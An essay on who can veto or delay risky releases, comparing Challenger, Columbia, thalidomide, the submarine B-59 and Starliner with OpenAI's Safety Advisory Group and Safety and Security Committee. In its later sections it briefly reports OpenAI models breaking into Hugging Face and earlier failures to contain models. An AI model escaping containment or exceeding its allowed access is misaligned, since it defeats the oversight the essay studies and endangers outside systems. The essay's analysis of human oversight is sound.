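When OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it contained no veto points. The testers and the advisory group could not block a release, as in the 2025 version. The company's leaders decided whether to release, although the board could overrule them. A decision to go ahead and a decision to stop were handled in the same way.

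Mowshowitz proposed that all four groups should have to approve a potentially risky release, or continued development of a model past a checkpoint. A group could still disagree with a decision without vetoing it. He also wanted each group to have a "big red button" that would halt everything in an emergency until people had time to consider what to do. One of his reasons was the Challenger launch, where engineers could advise against launching but could not forbid it.

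The best argument for his proposal is that a company can release a wrongly withheld model next month, but may not be able to undo the harm from a dangerous release. The earlier arithmetic illustrates the benefit, since four independent groups that each catch half of unsafe models would together stop 94 percent of them.

One objection to those groups is delay, since they would also stop 18.5 percent of safe models. Even when no reviewer objects, four reviews take longer than one, and each week matters to a lab racing its rivals. The lab can shorten the wait by running the reviews at the same time. It can do less about needless stops, except by giving reviewers better evidence.

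Another objection is that vetoes may lead a company to weaken its thresholds. If a model that crosses a danger threshold needs four approvals, executives have a reason to set the threshold higher, and the people who interpret a borderline score have a reason to place it just below the threshold. A veto over releases is therefore worth little to someone who has no say over which releases need approval. Mowshowitz himself warned that a company can easily satisfy safety requirements on paper if it treats them as boxes to tick.

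Pressure on the veto holders may be the most serious problem. Everyone will blame a person who stops a launch alone, and the executive who wants the launch may control that person's budget or promotion. The jurors who went along with verdicts they disagreed with had less to fear. Suppose pressure makes three independent holders each object to only 20 percent of unsafe models instead of 50 percent. Together they would stop 49 percent, slightly fewer than one holder who felt free to object.

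Mowshowitz would give the vetoes to groups, which makes them less useful to an individual dissenter. If a group of five decides by majority, and the other four are as likely to favor release as those in the first example, a doubter again has a 4.86 percent chance of casting the deciding vote. The veto helps that person only if they lead the group or can persuade two colleagues, which is still easier than persuading the chief executive and the board.

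A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. Suppose a lab has five independent reviewers, any one of whom can hold a release for a week, but a second reviewer must object to extend the hold. With the same error rates as before, 97 percent of unsafe models and 23 percent of safe ones would wait a week. If nobody changed their mind, 81 percent of the unsafe models and 2.3 percent of the safe ones would wait longer. A lone dissenter could not block the release permanently, but would have a week to find another reviewer who agrees.

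## Four decisions outside AI: Challenger, Columbia, thalidomide and the submarine B-59

Accident inquiries and archives record what happened when a few experts objected to a real danger and someone more powerful wanted to go ahead. Engineers lost the argument over the space shuttle flights of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. A drug reviewer kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, and a Soviet naval officer aboard the submarine B-59 may have helped prevent a nuclear attack in 1962.

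### Challenger: a recommendation reversed in half an hour

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger from Florida at 9:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986. The afternoon before, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall well below freezing overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments, and cold hardened the rubber, so it sealed more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared this to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes his testimony and reconstructs the night almost hour by hour.

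At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol and NASA began a conference call, on which Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. George Hardy, of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol could therefore veto the launch in practice, and at that point it had done so.

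The engineers' evidence had a gap. On the 53°F flight a year earlier, hot gas had leaked past a primary seal and left jet-black grease along a 110-degree arc of one joint. Boisjoly wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that his memory of inspecting that hardware drove him to act. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly said the damage on the colder flight was much worse, but when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Since October, he had been trying to get more data on how cold rubber behaves. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April.

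Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading the managers. Boisjoly later testified that nobody in the room had spoken in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and it now recommended launching. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

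Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening his team instead tried to prove that the motor would fail, "and we were unable to do that". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible because most of the seals held. The two boosters had six of these joints between them, and one failed. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

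The objection never reached the people with the final say. Reinartz decided not to pass it up. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay, but NASA managers told him that it was not his concern. They then telephoned the shuttle programme manager about bad weather for the booster recovery ships, and did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. Hindsight may have influenced his testimony, but the Rogers Commission also thought a launch that day "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

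### Columbia: a request for pictures

The shuttle Columbia reached orbit on 16 January 2003. The next morning, NASA engineers reviewing film of the launch saw debris hit the spacecraft, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*. The debris was a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank, and it had struck the left wing. No one had ever seen such a large strike so late in the climb, according to a NASA training case study for managers (2011). The film could not show how bad the damage was. Classified Department of Defense equipment might have shown it, and Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing the film, asked a shuttle manager to look into using it.

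Rodney Rocha, an engineer at NASA's Johnson Space Center, helped lead the team assessing the strike. Four days into the flight, he emailed to ask whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing. Nobody replied, and *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists this as one of eight opportunities investigators thought NASA missed. Rocha also asked his engineering managers to seek pictures from outside the agency.

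The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the requests failed. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures. The people she asked didn't know of one, and she ended the effort without asking Rocha's team. Rocha then drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his managers.

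The engineers needed pictures to show that the damage was serious, but they could not get pictures without first showing that it was. They instead used a computer model that NASA had developed for much smaller debris. In their presentation, they concluded that Columbia could land safely, but the uncertainties they included got little attention as the message passed upwards. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

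While the investigation was still under way, Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome, Furniss reported. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if managers had discovered the damage early enough. Columbia's supplies could have lasted until about 15 February, and Atlantis could have been ready about five days earlier. The pictures therefore had to be taken by a certain date for a rescue to be possible, but nobody had worked out that date at the time.

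### Thalidomide: an application that was never complete

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell company applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the agency in August. It was her second review, and her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy one, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

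The rules favoured Merrell. A drug was approved automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains that Kelsey could deny the application only by proving the drug unsafe, which she had no data to do. But she could tell the company that its application was incomplete, and when the company sent more material, another 60 days began, so she only had to find gaps in Merrell's evidence. She first did so in November 1960 and kept finding them for more than a year.

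Kelsey had support. The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the file with her had doubts too, and her superiors did not overrule her when Merrell complained. Her husband Ellis, also a pharmacologist, wrote her a memo about the application in December. *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (KevinMD, 2019) describes the memo and the months of pressure from Joseph Murray, Merrell's contact man.

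Her case grew stronger in early 1961, when she read a letter in a British medical journal linking thalidomide to nerve damage. On 25 May she wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known of such evidence without frankly disclosing it. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) quotes her recalling that he found her letter "slightly libelous". She also started asking whether the drug was safe in pregnancy.

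Kelsey did not know that thalidomide was already injuring babies in Europe. On 29 November 1961 its German manufacturer told Merrell that it was withdrawing the drug, and Murray telephoned Kelsey the next day, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

Kelsey's objections blocked sales but not the supply of free samples. Merrell had given American doctors more than two million pills for what it called clinical trials, and some American babies were born with the same injuries. Later in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was safe and effective. It also ended automatic approval, so later reviewers would not need to keep restarting the clock to hold back a drug.

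### B-59: what Arkhipov may have done

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were trying to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface near Cuba. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and had orders to drop only practice charges, which made a loud bang. In an account published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, a lieutenant on one destroyer later said that his crew resented the order and had packed hand grenades into toilet roll tubes so that they would explode near the hull. The submarine had been out of radio contact for two days, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, feared that war had started.

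The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, whose recollections appear in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). According to Orlov, Savitsky flew into a rage, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. He then calmed down. After consulting Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, he decided to surface. Orlov describes this consultation but not the two-to-one vote of popular retellings, in which Arkhipov alone refused.

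The other accounts differ from Orlov's, and from one another, on several points.

- **The order.** The National Security Archive calls Orlov's depiction of it controversial. But Peace News compares it with the accounts of two other officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov, and finds all three agreeing that Savitsky ordered the torpedo's preparation under water and then changed his mind.
- **The most dangerous moment.** Orlov puts it before the submarine surfaced. Arkhipov, speaking in 1997, described aircraft flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower after it had surfaced, firing their cannons and blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights, as History News Network reports. The National Security Archive says only that his talk "implicitly confirms" that Savitsky could have used the torpedo.
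- **Why B-59 surfaced.** The historian Serhii Plokhy concluded from Leonenko's and Mikhailov's accounts that its batteries were running down, Ross writes. If so, Arkhipov did not need to talk anyone into surfacing.
- **Arkhipov's authority.** Several accounts state that Savitsky needed the consent of both other officers to fire. Peace News also describes Arkhipov as Savitsky's superior, which would make him a poor example of a powerless dissenter.

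There is good evidence that the captain came close to using the torpedo, and reasonable evidence that Arkhipov urged restraint. This evidence does not show that the torpedo would have hit a ship if Arkhipov had been on another submarine.

### Who had to prove what

The table compares the cases on the conditions that might explain their different outcomes.

| | Burden of proof | Could the dissenter block it? | Allies | Evidence | Deadline |
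|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | On the engineers, to show the seals would fail | No, but their company could | Thompson, McDonald | Photographs and flight history | Launch the next morning |
| Columbia | On the engineers, to show a need for pictures | No | Rocha's team | Film of the strike and a computer model | A rescue window nobody had calculated |
| Thalidomide | On Kelsey to refuse, on Merrell to complete its file | Yes, while her superiors backed her | Fellow reviewers, her husband | Missing data, then reports of nerve damage | 60 days, renewable |
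| B-59 | Unclear | Yes, if the captain needed his consent | Perhaps Maslennikov | Little beyond the Americans' behaviour | Probably minutes |

Asch found that an ally makes it easier to speak up, but having one doesn't explain which of these dissenters succeeded. Boisjoly and Thompson objected together more than once, and the managers went ahead anyway. Kelsey, and perhaps Arkhipov, could block the decision by withholding agreement, which the shuttle engineers could not do. Four cases can't establish that this power made the difference, because the burden of proof and the deadline also varied.

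Changing the burden of proof can reverse a decision even if nobody's view of the danger changes. Suppose a group puts the chance of a serious fault at 15 percent. The group will launch if the rule is to stop only when the chance is above 50 percent, but it will wait if the rule is to launch only when the chance is below 5 percent.

The rule also determines who needs more evidence, and how much. At 15 percent, the odds of a fault are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Under the first rule, a dissenter has to raise them to 1, which takes evidence about 5.7 times as likely to appear if the fault exists as if it doesn't. Under the second rule, the dissenter needs no more evidence, but the people who want to launch need evidence about 3.4 times as likely to appear if there is no fault as if there is one.

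Each threshold assumes something about how bad the two mistakes are. Suppose that launching with the fault does *R* times as much harm as a needless delay. If the chance of a fault is 15 percent, waiting is better when 0.15 × *R* is more than 0.85, which means *R* is above about 5.7. A 50 percent threshold makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad, and a 5 percent threshold only if launching with the fault is 19 times worse. Almost everyone would say that losing a crew is at least six times as bad as postponing a flight. But nobody on the Challenger call stated a probability or a threshold, so nobody had to defend one.

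Rocha's request should have had to meet an even lower threshold, because he was asking for pictures, not an end to the mission. When a dissenter asks for information that is easy to get, anyone who refuses should have to explain why.

Boisjoly's side might have done better with a narrower argument. On the first call that afternoon, Thiokol favoured delaying the launch only until noon or later on launch day. By evening it was recommending a minimum of 53°F, which Mulloy could attack as a new rule that might ground the shuttle for months. McDonald argued instead from the motor's qualification limit, which he understood to be 40°F. He told the NASA managers he could see why they disputed the 53°F limit, but not how they could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine,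 because a huge mass of propellant would barely cool in a few hours of extreme cold. The launch director might have wanted to hear this argument about what NASA's own requirement meant, but McDonald made it to the same managers who had decided not to tell the director about the dispute.

### Did anyone suppress the dissent?

The usual account of Challenger is that managers under pressure overrode engineers who knew better. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the centre that managed the boosters, says the commission's interpretation, which blamed managers and poor communication, has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed that interpretation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers broke few rules the night before the launch, and that the real mistake had built up over years through a process she called the normalisation of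 deviance. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises this process as the gradual redefinition of anomalies as normal.

The inquiry's record supports much of this. NASA had listed the O-rings since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a seal eroded badly, it placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. The shuttle programme manager found afterwards that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system for tracking anomalies never picked it up. Boisjoly himself had accepted a rationale for continuing to fly in normal conditions, and the main chart he showed that night came unchanged from an earlier presentation of that rationale.

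On Vaughan's account, then, Mulloy and Hardy were applying their usual standards. Engineers had to support claims with numbers, and Boisjoly had none. Hardy testified that, as far as he knew, anyone on the call was free to speak.

Her account explains less well why Thiokol changed its answer in half an hour with hardly any new evidence. Lund said NASA had never challenged him that way before. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at NASA's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". The two explanations are compatible, since years of accepted erosion made a 53°F limit look like an overreaction and NASA's displeasure made it hard for Thiokol to insist on the limit.

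Columbia followed the same pattern over a longer period. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, early shuttle engineers treated foam loss as dangerous, and parts of the heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. By 2003 foam had come off on many flights that landed safely. The board's report compares the two accidents at length, but Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that compares them, so it does not independently confirm her theory.

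If she is right, a dissenter's best chance comes long before the final meeting. Someone who had contested the first waiver in 1985 would have had months to get data on cold rubber, and would have been defending a rule NASA had just made. The equivalent at an AI lab is the first time a team calls a missed safety target acceptable and ships the model.

### What NASA changed after Columbia

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority that would control NASA's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually gave this authority to specialists in engineering, safety and crew health. The projects they check do not fund them, so a project manager cannot cut their budget for raising a problem.

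NASA also created a formal route for dissent. A team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or file a dissenting opinion. If they file one, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The dispute then goes to the next level of management and can reach the head of the agency. If Boisjoly had been able to use this procedure, Reinartz could not properly have kept the argument to himself. The procedure does not give the dissenter a veto, and it works only if someone is willing to put their name to an objection, which Rocha was not quite ready to do.

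Routine heat shield inspections may have helped more, though they are less celebrated. When shuttles flew again in 2005, NASA began inspecting the shield in orbit on every mission, so engineers no longer had to push for pictures.

### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the capsule temporarily lost the ability to move forward. Four of the thrusters started working again and it docked. Engineers spent the summer trying to work out whether it could safely bring the astronauts home. On 24 August NASA decided to send it back empty and return them in a SpaceX capsule.

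NASA had advantages that it lacked in 1986 and 2003. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advise NASA and Congress on safety, describes them in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). NASA could use another spacecraft, and the station could house the astronauts for an extra two or three months. The parts of the test that needed a crew were already complete. An objector was therefore asking NASA to accept an inconvenience, and the deadline could move.

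Officials also had the shuttle accidents in mind. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he had been "hyper-focused" on combating organisational silence, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). When rumours of formal dissents spread, officials replied that there was not yet a decision to dissent from. They later said the final decision was unanimous. If it was, the formal dissent procedure had little effect on the outcome, except perhaps by making managers expect that someone would use it.

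The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had watched closely, gave the first outside verdict. It praised NASA for presuming risk and demanding proof of safety instead of "forcing dissenters to prove otherwise", and thought the independent technical experts had an appropriate voice. It also noticed confusion about who was in charge. Boeing ran one meeting that assessed the data, a NASA board then asked for more analysis, and the panel could not tell how a safety requirement for some of the capsule's thrusters had been waived.

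A NASA investigation released in February 2026 drew on 66 interviews and gave a much worse picture. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes it at length. Some people felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, the same reversal Lund described 40 years earlier. Interviewees thought that strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme were lobbying for the capsule, and the investigators found that this discouraged dissent. One person compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". People also went to every meeting because they feared that managers would make the decision at one they missed. Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures* reported that staff outside Boeing and the crew programme felt excluded.

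The disagreement may be partly about timing. Roulette quotes the investigators on "defensive, unhealthy, contentious meetings" early in the mission, whereas the panel judged how the whole process ended. The two groups also had different sources. Panel members attended formal reviews, where senior leaders could insist on proof of safety, while the investigators heard from engineers about the daily meetings. A lab's leaders could make the same mistake as the panel if they judged how their company treats dissent only by the final release meeting.

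Pressure had built up well before the Starliner flight. NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Central Florida Public Media, *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission*, 2026). For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, a launch date was less than six months away. When a launch is always a few months off, engineers have no good time to raise a problem that takes a year to fix.

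NASA had also failed to declare a mishap or a close call during the flight. The safety panel later said this contradicted the intent of NASA's own rules, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. A panel member said that a prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. In 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and the panel recommended requiring timely declarations, according to NASA's announcement. In June 2026 the next flight, an uncrewed one, still had no firm date and could be up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

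### Hindsight and famous cases

The empty capsule landed safely in September 2024. The Space Review wrote at the time that none of its problems would have stopped the astronauts from returning in it. The safety panel, however, thought a thruster failure during the return confirmed that leaving them behind was wise. The 2026 investigators added that the failure left only one working thruster for controlling the capsule in one direction, and that losing it too would have killed a crew. If the decision was right, it was because nobody could say in August how the thrusters would behave, and that reason would hold even if every thruster had worked perfectly.

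Challenger is harder to see this way because the outcome was so terrible. If Thiokol had held firm and NASA had launched safely on a warmer day, nobody would have known whether the delay saved seven lives. Mulloy might have remembered it as the time a contractor invented a temperature limit overnight, and Boisjoly would have had less credibility the next time he objected. At a 15 percent risk, 85 of every 100 launches that went ahead over an objection would go well, and each would seem to show that the objector worried too much.

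These cases are famous because the dissenters were right, or because people believe they were. There is no comparable literature on engineers who demanded a delay over a part that was fine. Kelsey's reputation rests on one drug, and the faults she first found in its file had nothing to do with birth defects. A reviewer who applied her standards to a harmless and useful drug would have kept it from patients for the same 18 months, and newspapers would not have covered the delay.

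## Who can stop a release at the frontier labs, and how often they have

Frances Kelsey could delay thalidomide because the rules let her return an incomplete application. The frontier labs' published safety policies show whether anyone there has similar power over a new model. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's arrangements are unusually well documented because two state attorneys general negotiated over them and the chair of its safety committee testified under oath in a lawsuit.

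### Who recommends and who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's leadership also appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. OpenAI says this mixes experience with fresh perspectives. It also means that a member who often opposes launches can serve another term only if the people who wanted to launch reappoint them.

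The chair makes any final decisions SAG needs to make, without requiring consensus or a vote. The chair can recommend for or against release in the group's name even if every other member disagrees. A dissenter's influence inside SAG so depends heavily on whether they are the chair, a role OpenAI expects to rotate among people its leadership picks.

SAG can't stop a launch by refusing to finish its review. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". SAG can ask for missing evidence, as Kelsey did, but this wouldn't block a launch because the chief executive doesn't have to wait for the answer.

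The group has the final say on some smaller questions. It decides which models need the full process and approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It can also request in-depth studies when automated tests suggest that a model is near the Critical level. A member who persuades the group on one of these questions changes the evidence that reaches the chief executive, which may matter more than a vote on the final recommendation.

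OpenAI staff outside the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, though the company may withhold highly sensitive details. A dissenter can therefore find out whether the leadership went against SAG's advice. But the leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework, so it can change a rule it finds inconvenient after asking for SAG's opinion.

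### Has the 2026 rewrite changed these rules?

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework. It gave two main reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and early evidence suggested that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. The company described stronger security and monitoring, but no change in who appoints SAG or who makes the decision.

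On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards during research, internal use and release. The April 2025 text still appears to contain the latest published rules on who decides.

The update was late by OpenAI's own standard, because the company had expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was supposed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. Instead, it rated Astra as possibly Critical, paused many of the affected workloads and worked out the safeguards as it went. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the company was improvising when it should have had standards ready. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to stop work on Astra could have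 quoted the framework's sentence about halting development, but the same framework lets the chief executive decide whether improvised safeguards are good enough.

The framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, is also out of date in referring to one board of directors, because OpenAI now has two. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated public purpose) that builds the models. The framework predates an agreement with the attorneys general that lets a Foundation committee halt releases. It doesn't mention that power, so an employee would have to read the agreement to learn about it.

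OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has more legal force. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model unless safeguards reduce its remaining risk to acceptable levels. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer breaches its own framework. The fine is trivial for OpenAI, but a dissenter who can point to a breach is reporting a violation of the law, not just a disagreement about risk.

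OpenAI also defines serious harm more broadly in this document, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far below those in the Preparedness Framework, so someone worried about an attack that might kill 200 people has a stronger argument under the newer document. But the newer document is weaker in other respects. It applies mainly to models released outside the company, and critics note that it leaves out the promise to stop developing a model at the Critical level. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

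### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the strongest check on the chief executive's decision. Its power comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed after reviewing it for a year and securing 20 concessions. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection. According to Not For Private Gain's summary, the terms most relevant to a release are these:

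- The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board and oversees safety and security across the company.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting the release of a model.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
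- Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

The rule about the mission helps a dissenting director. If a colleague says that a two-month delay would cost a billion dollars in sales, the dissenter can reply that directors aren't allowed to consider lost sales. The colleague can still object to the delay in terms of the mission, for example by arguing that humanity will be worse off if a less careful rival gets ahead. That argument may be right, which makes the rule hard to enforce.

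The SSC's exact power is uncertain. The agreements also provide a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, and it hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

Whether a lone dissenter succeeds could depend on whether the committee must approve a release or must vote to halt it. Suppose the committee has four members and decides by majority, so either action takes three votes. If the company needs approval, a two-two split blocks the release, and the dissenter needs only one ally. If the release goes ahead unless the committee halts it, the dissenter needs two. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the SSC as having "final authority" over releases, but that phrase could fit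 either rule.

The committee's full membership is also uncertain. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024 OpenAI listed three other members: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. All three were still Foundation directors in September 2026. If they were also still on the committee, it had five members once Paul Christiano joined that month.

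Christiano led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation made him a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards.

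The attorneys general wanted more separation between the boards, so they gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have at least one director, besides the SSC's chair, who served only on the Foundation's board. Critics complained in September that OpenAI had not yet named one. Christiano's appointment appears to meet the requirement.

It also puts a known sceptic on the committee. According to Jordan News, Christiano has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano's objections should have the influence of authentic dissent, since he held these views before he had the role. His power to act on them depends on the committee's unpublished voting rule and on whether his colleagues agree.

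### Two requests for a delay

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said that its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models many other times, and that the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony from the court transcript, criticizes OpenAI on many other points but counts the commitment about halting releases as met.

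As chair, Kolter was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in presenting the committee as effective. His testimony, given under oath, is still much better evidence than a company's general statement that it takes safety seriously, because he described particular delays and attributed them to the committee.

He doesn't appear to have told the court which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. It isn't public whether the members voted or whether either request began with one person. Kolter might have noticed a missing test and persuaded three colleagues who had been ready to approve the model, or all four members might have shared the concern from the start. The committee would have sent the company the same request in both cases, so the requests alone don't show whether one dissenter changed a release.

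We also can't work out a rate from two requests without knowing how many models the committee reviewed. Two delays would suggest a more assertive committee if it had reviewed ten models than if it had reviewed sixty. Both requests may predate the agreements with the attorneys general, since the SSC already existed when OpenAI published its framework in April 2025.

The lack of pushback could mean that the company's executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that caused the company little trouble. Kolter spoke of requesting a delay, not ordering one, so outsiders don't know what would happen if the chief executive refused. If OpenAI had agreed without complaint to the committee's request to hold back a finished flagship model for six months, that would be far stronger evidence that executives accept its authority.

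For a single dissenter, the requests for information may be the more useful precedent, because a committee member usually doesn't need to win a vote to ask a question. A member might ask how a model performs when an attacker has a full day with it instead of an hour. If the answer takes ten days and the committee won't finish its review without it, that member has delayed the launch by ten days without persuading anyone that the model is dangerous. SAG can't impose this kind of delay, because leadership can go ahead without SAG. It isn't publicly known whether an SSC member could insist on an answer without the chair's support.

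OpenAI announced other pauses in 2026 without crediting them to a person or committee. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended limited internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, and later restored some access. When OpenAI announced the two-week training pause in August, it said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also still on hold. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. These pauses followed failures that were hard to ignore, so they would probably have happened without a lone objector, though somebody may have argued for them against resistance.

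### Does the committee have enough independence and staff?

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and critics have found no sign that they have full-time staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September. The agreements require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. OpenAI hasn't published the contract for this support, so the committee may have help that outsiders don't know about.

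Kolter told the court that the company, by contrast, has about 200 people working on safety (*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The committee therefore probably learns about a model mainly from employees of the company that wants to release it. A member can question their report but will have trouble noticing omissions. Even two analysts who answered only to the committee could rerun a doubtful test, or tell a member that a worry was unfounded before it caused a delay.

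Recent reorganisations may have made the committee's job harder. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, having already dissolved two other safety groups, superalignment and AGI readiness. In July 2026 OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation, and its head of safety left. Kolter testified in May that other teams had taken on some of the earlier groups' research. The safety work may well continue, but committee members now have fewer people outside the research organisation to ask for an opinion.

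A committee with the power to halt a release can't use it on a danger that nobody has reported, and the Hugging Face break-in shows why that matters. Critics say the public doesn't know whether OpenAI told the SSC about earlier failures to contain its models. OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee the investigation of the incident, but that doesn't show whether the SSC had been told about the earlier failures.

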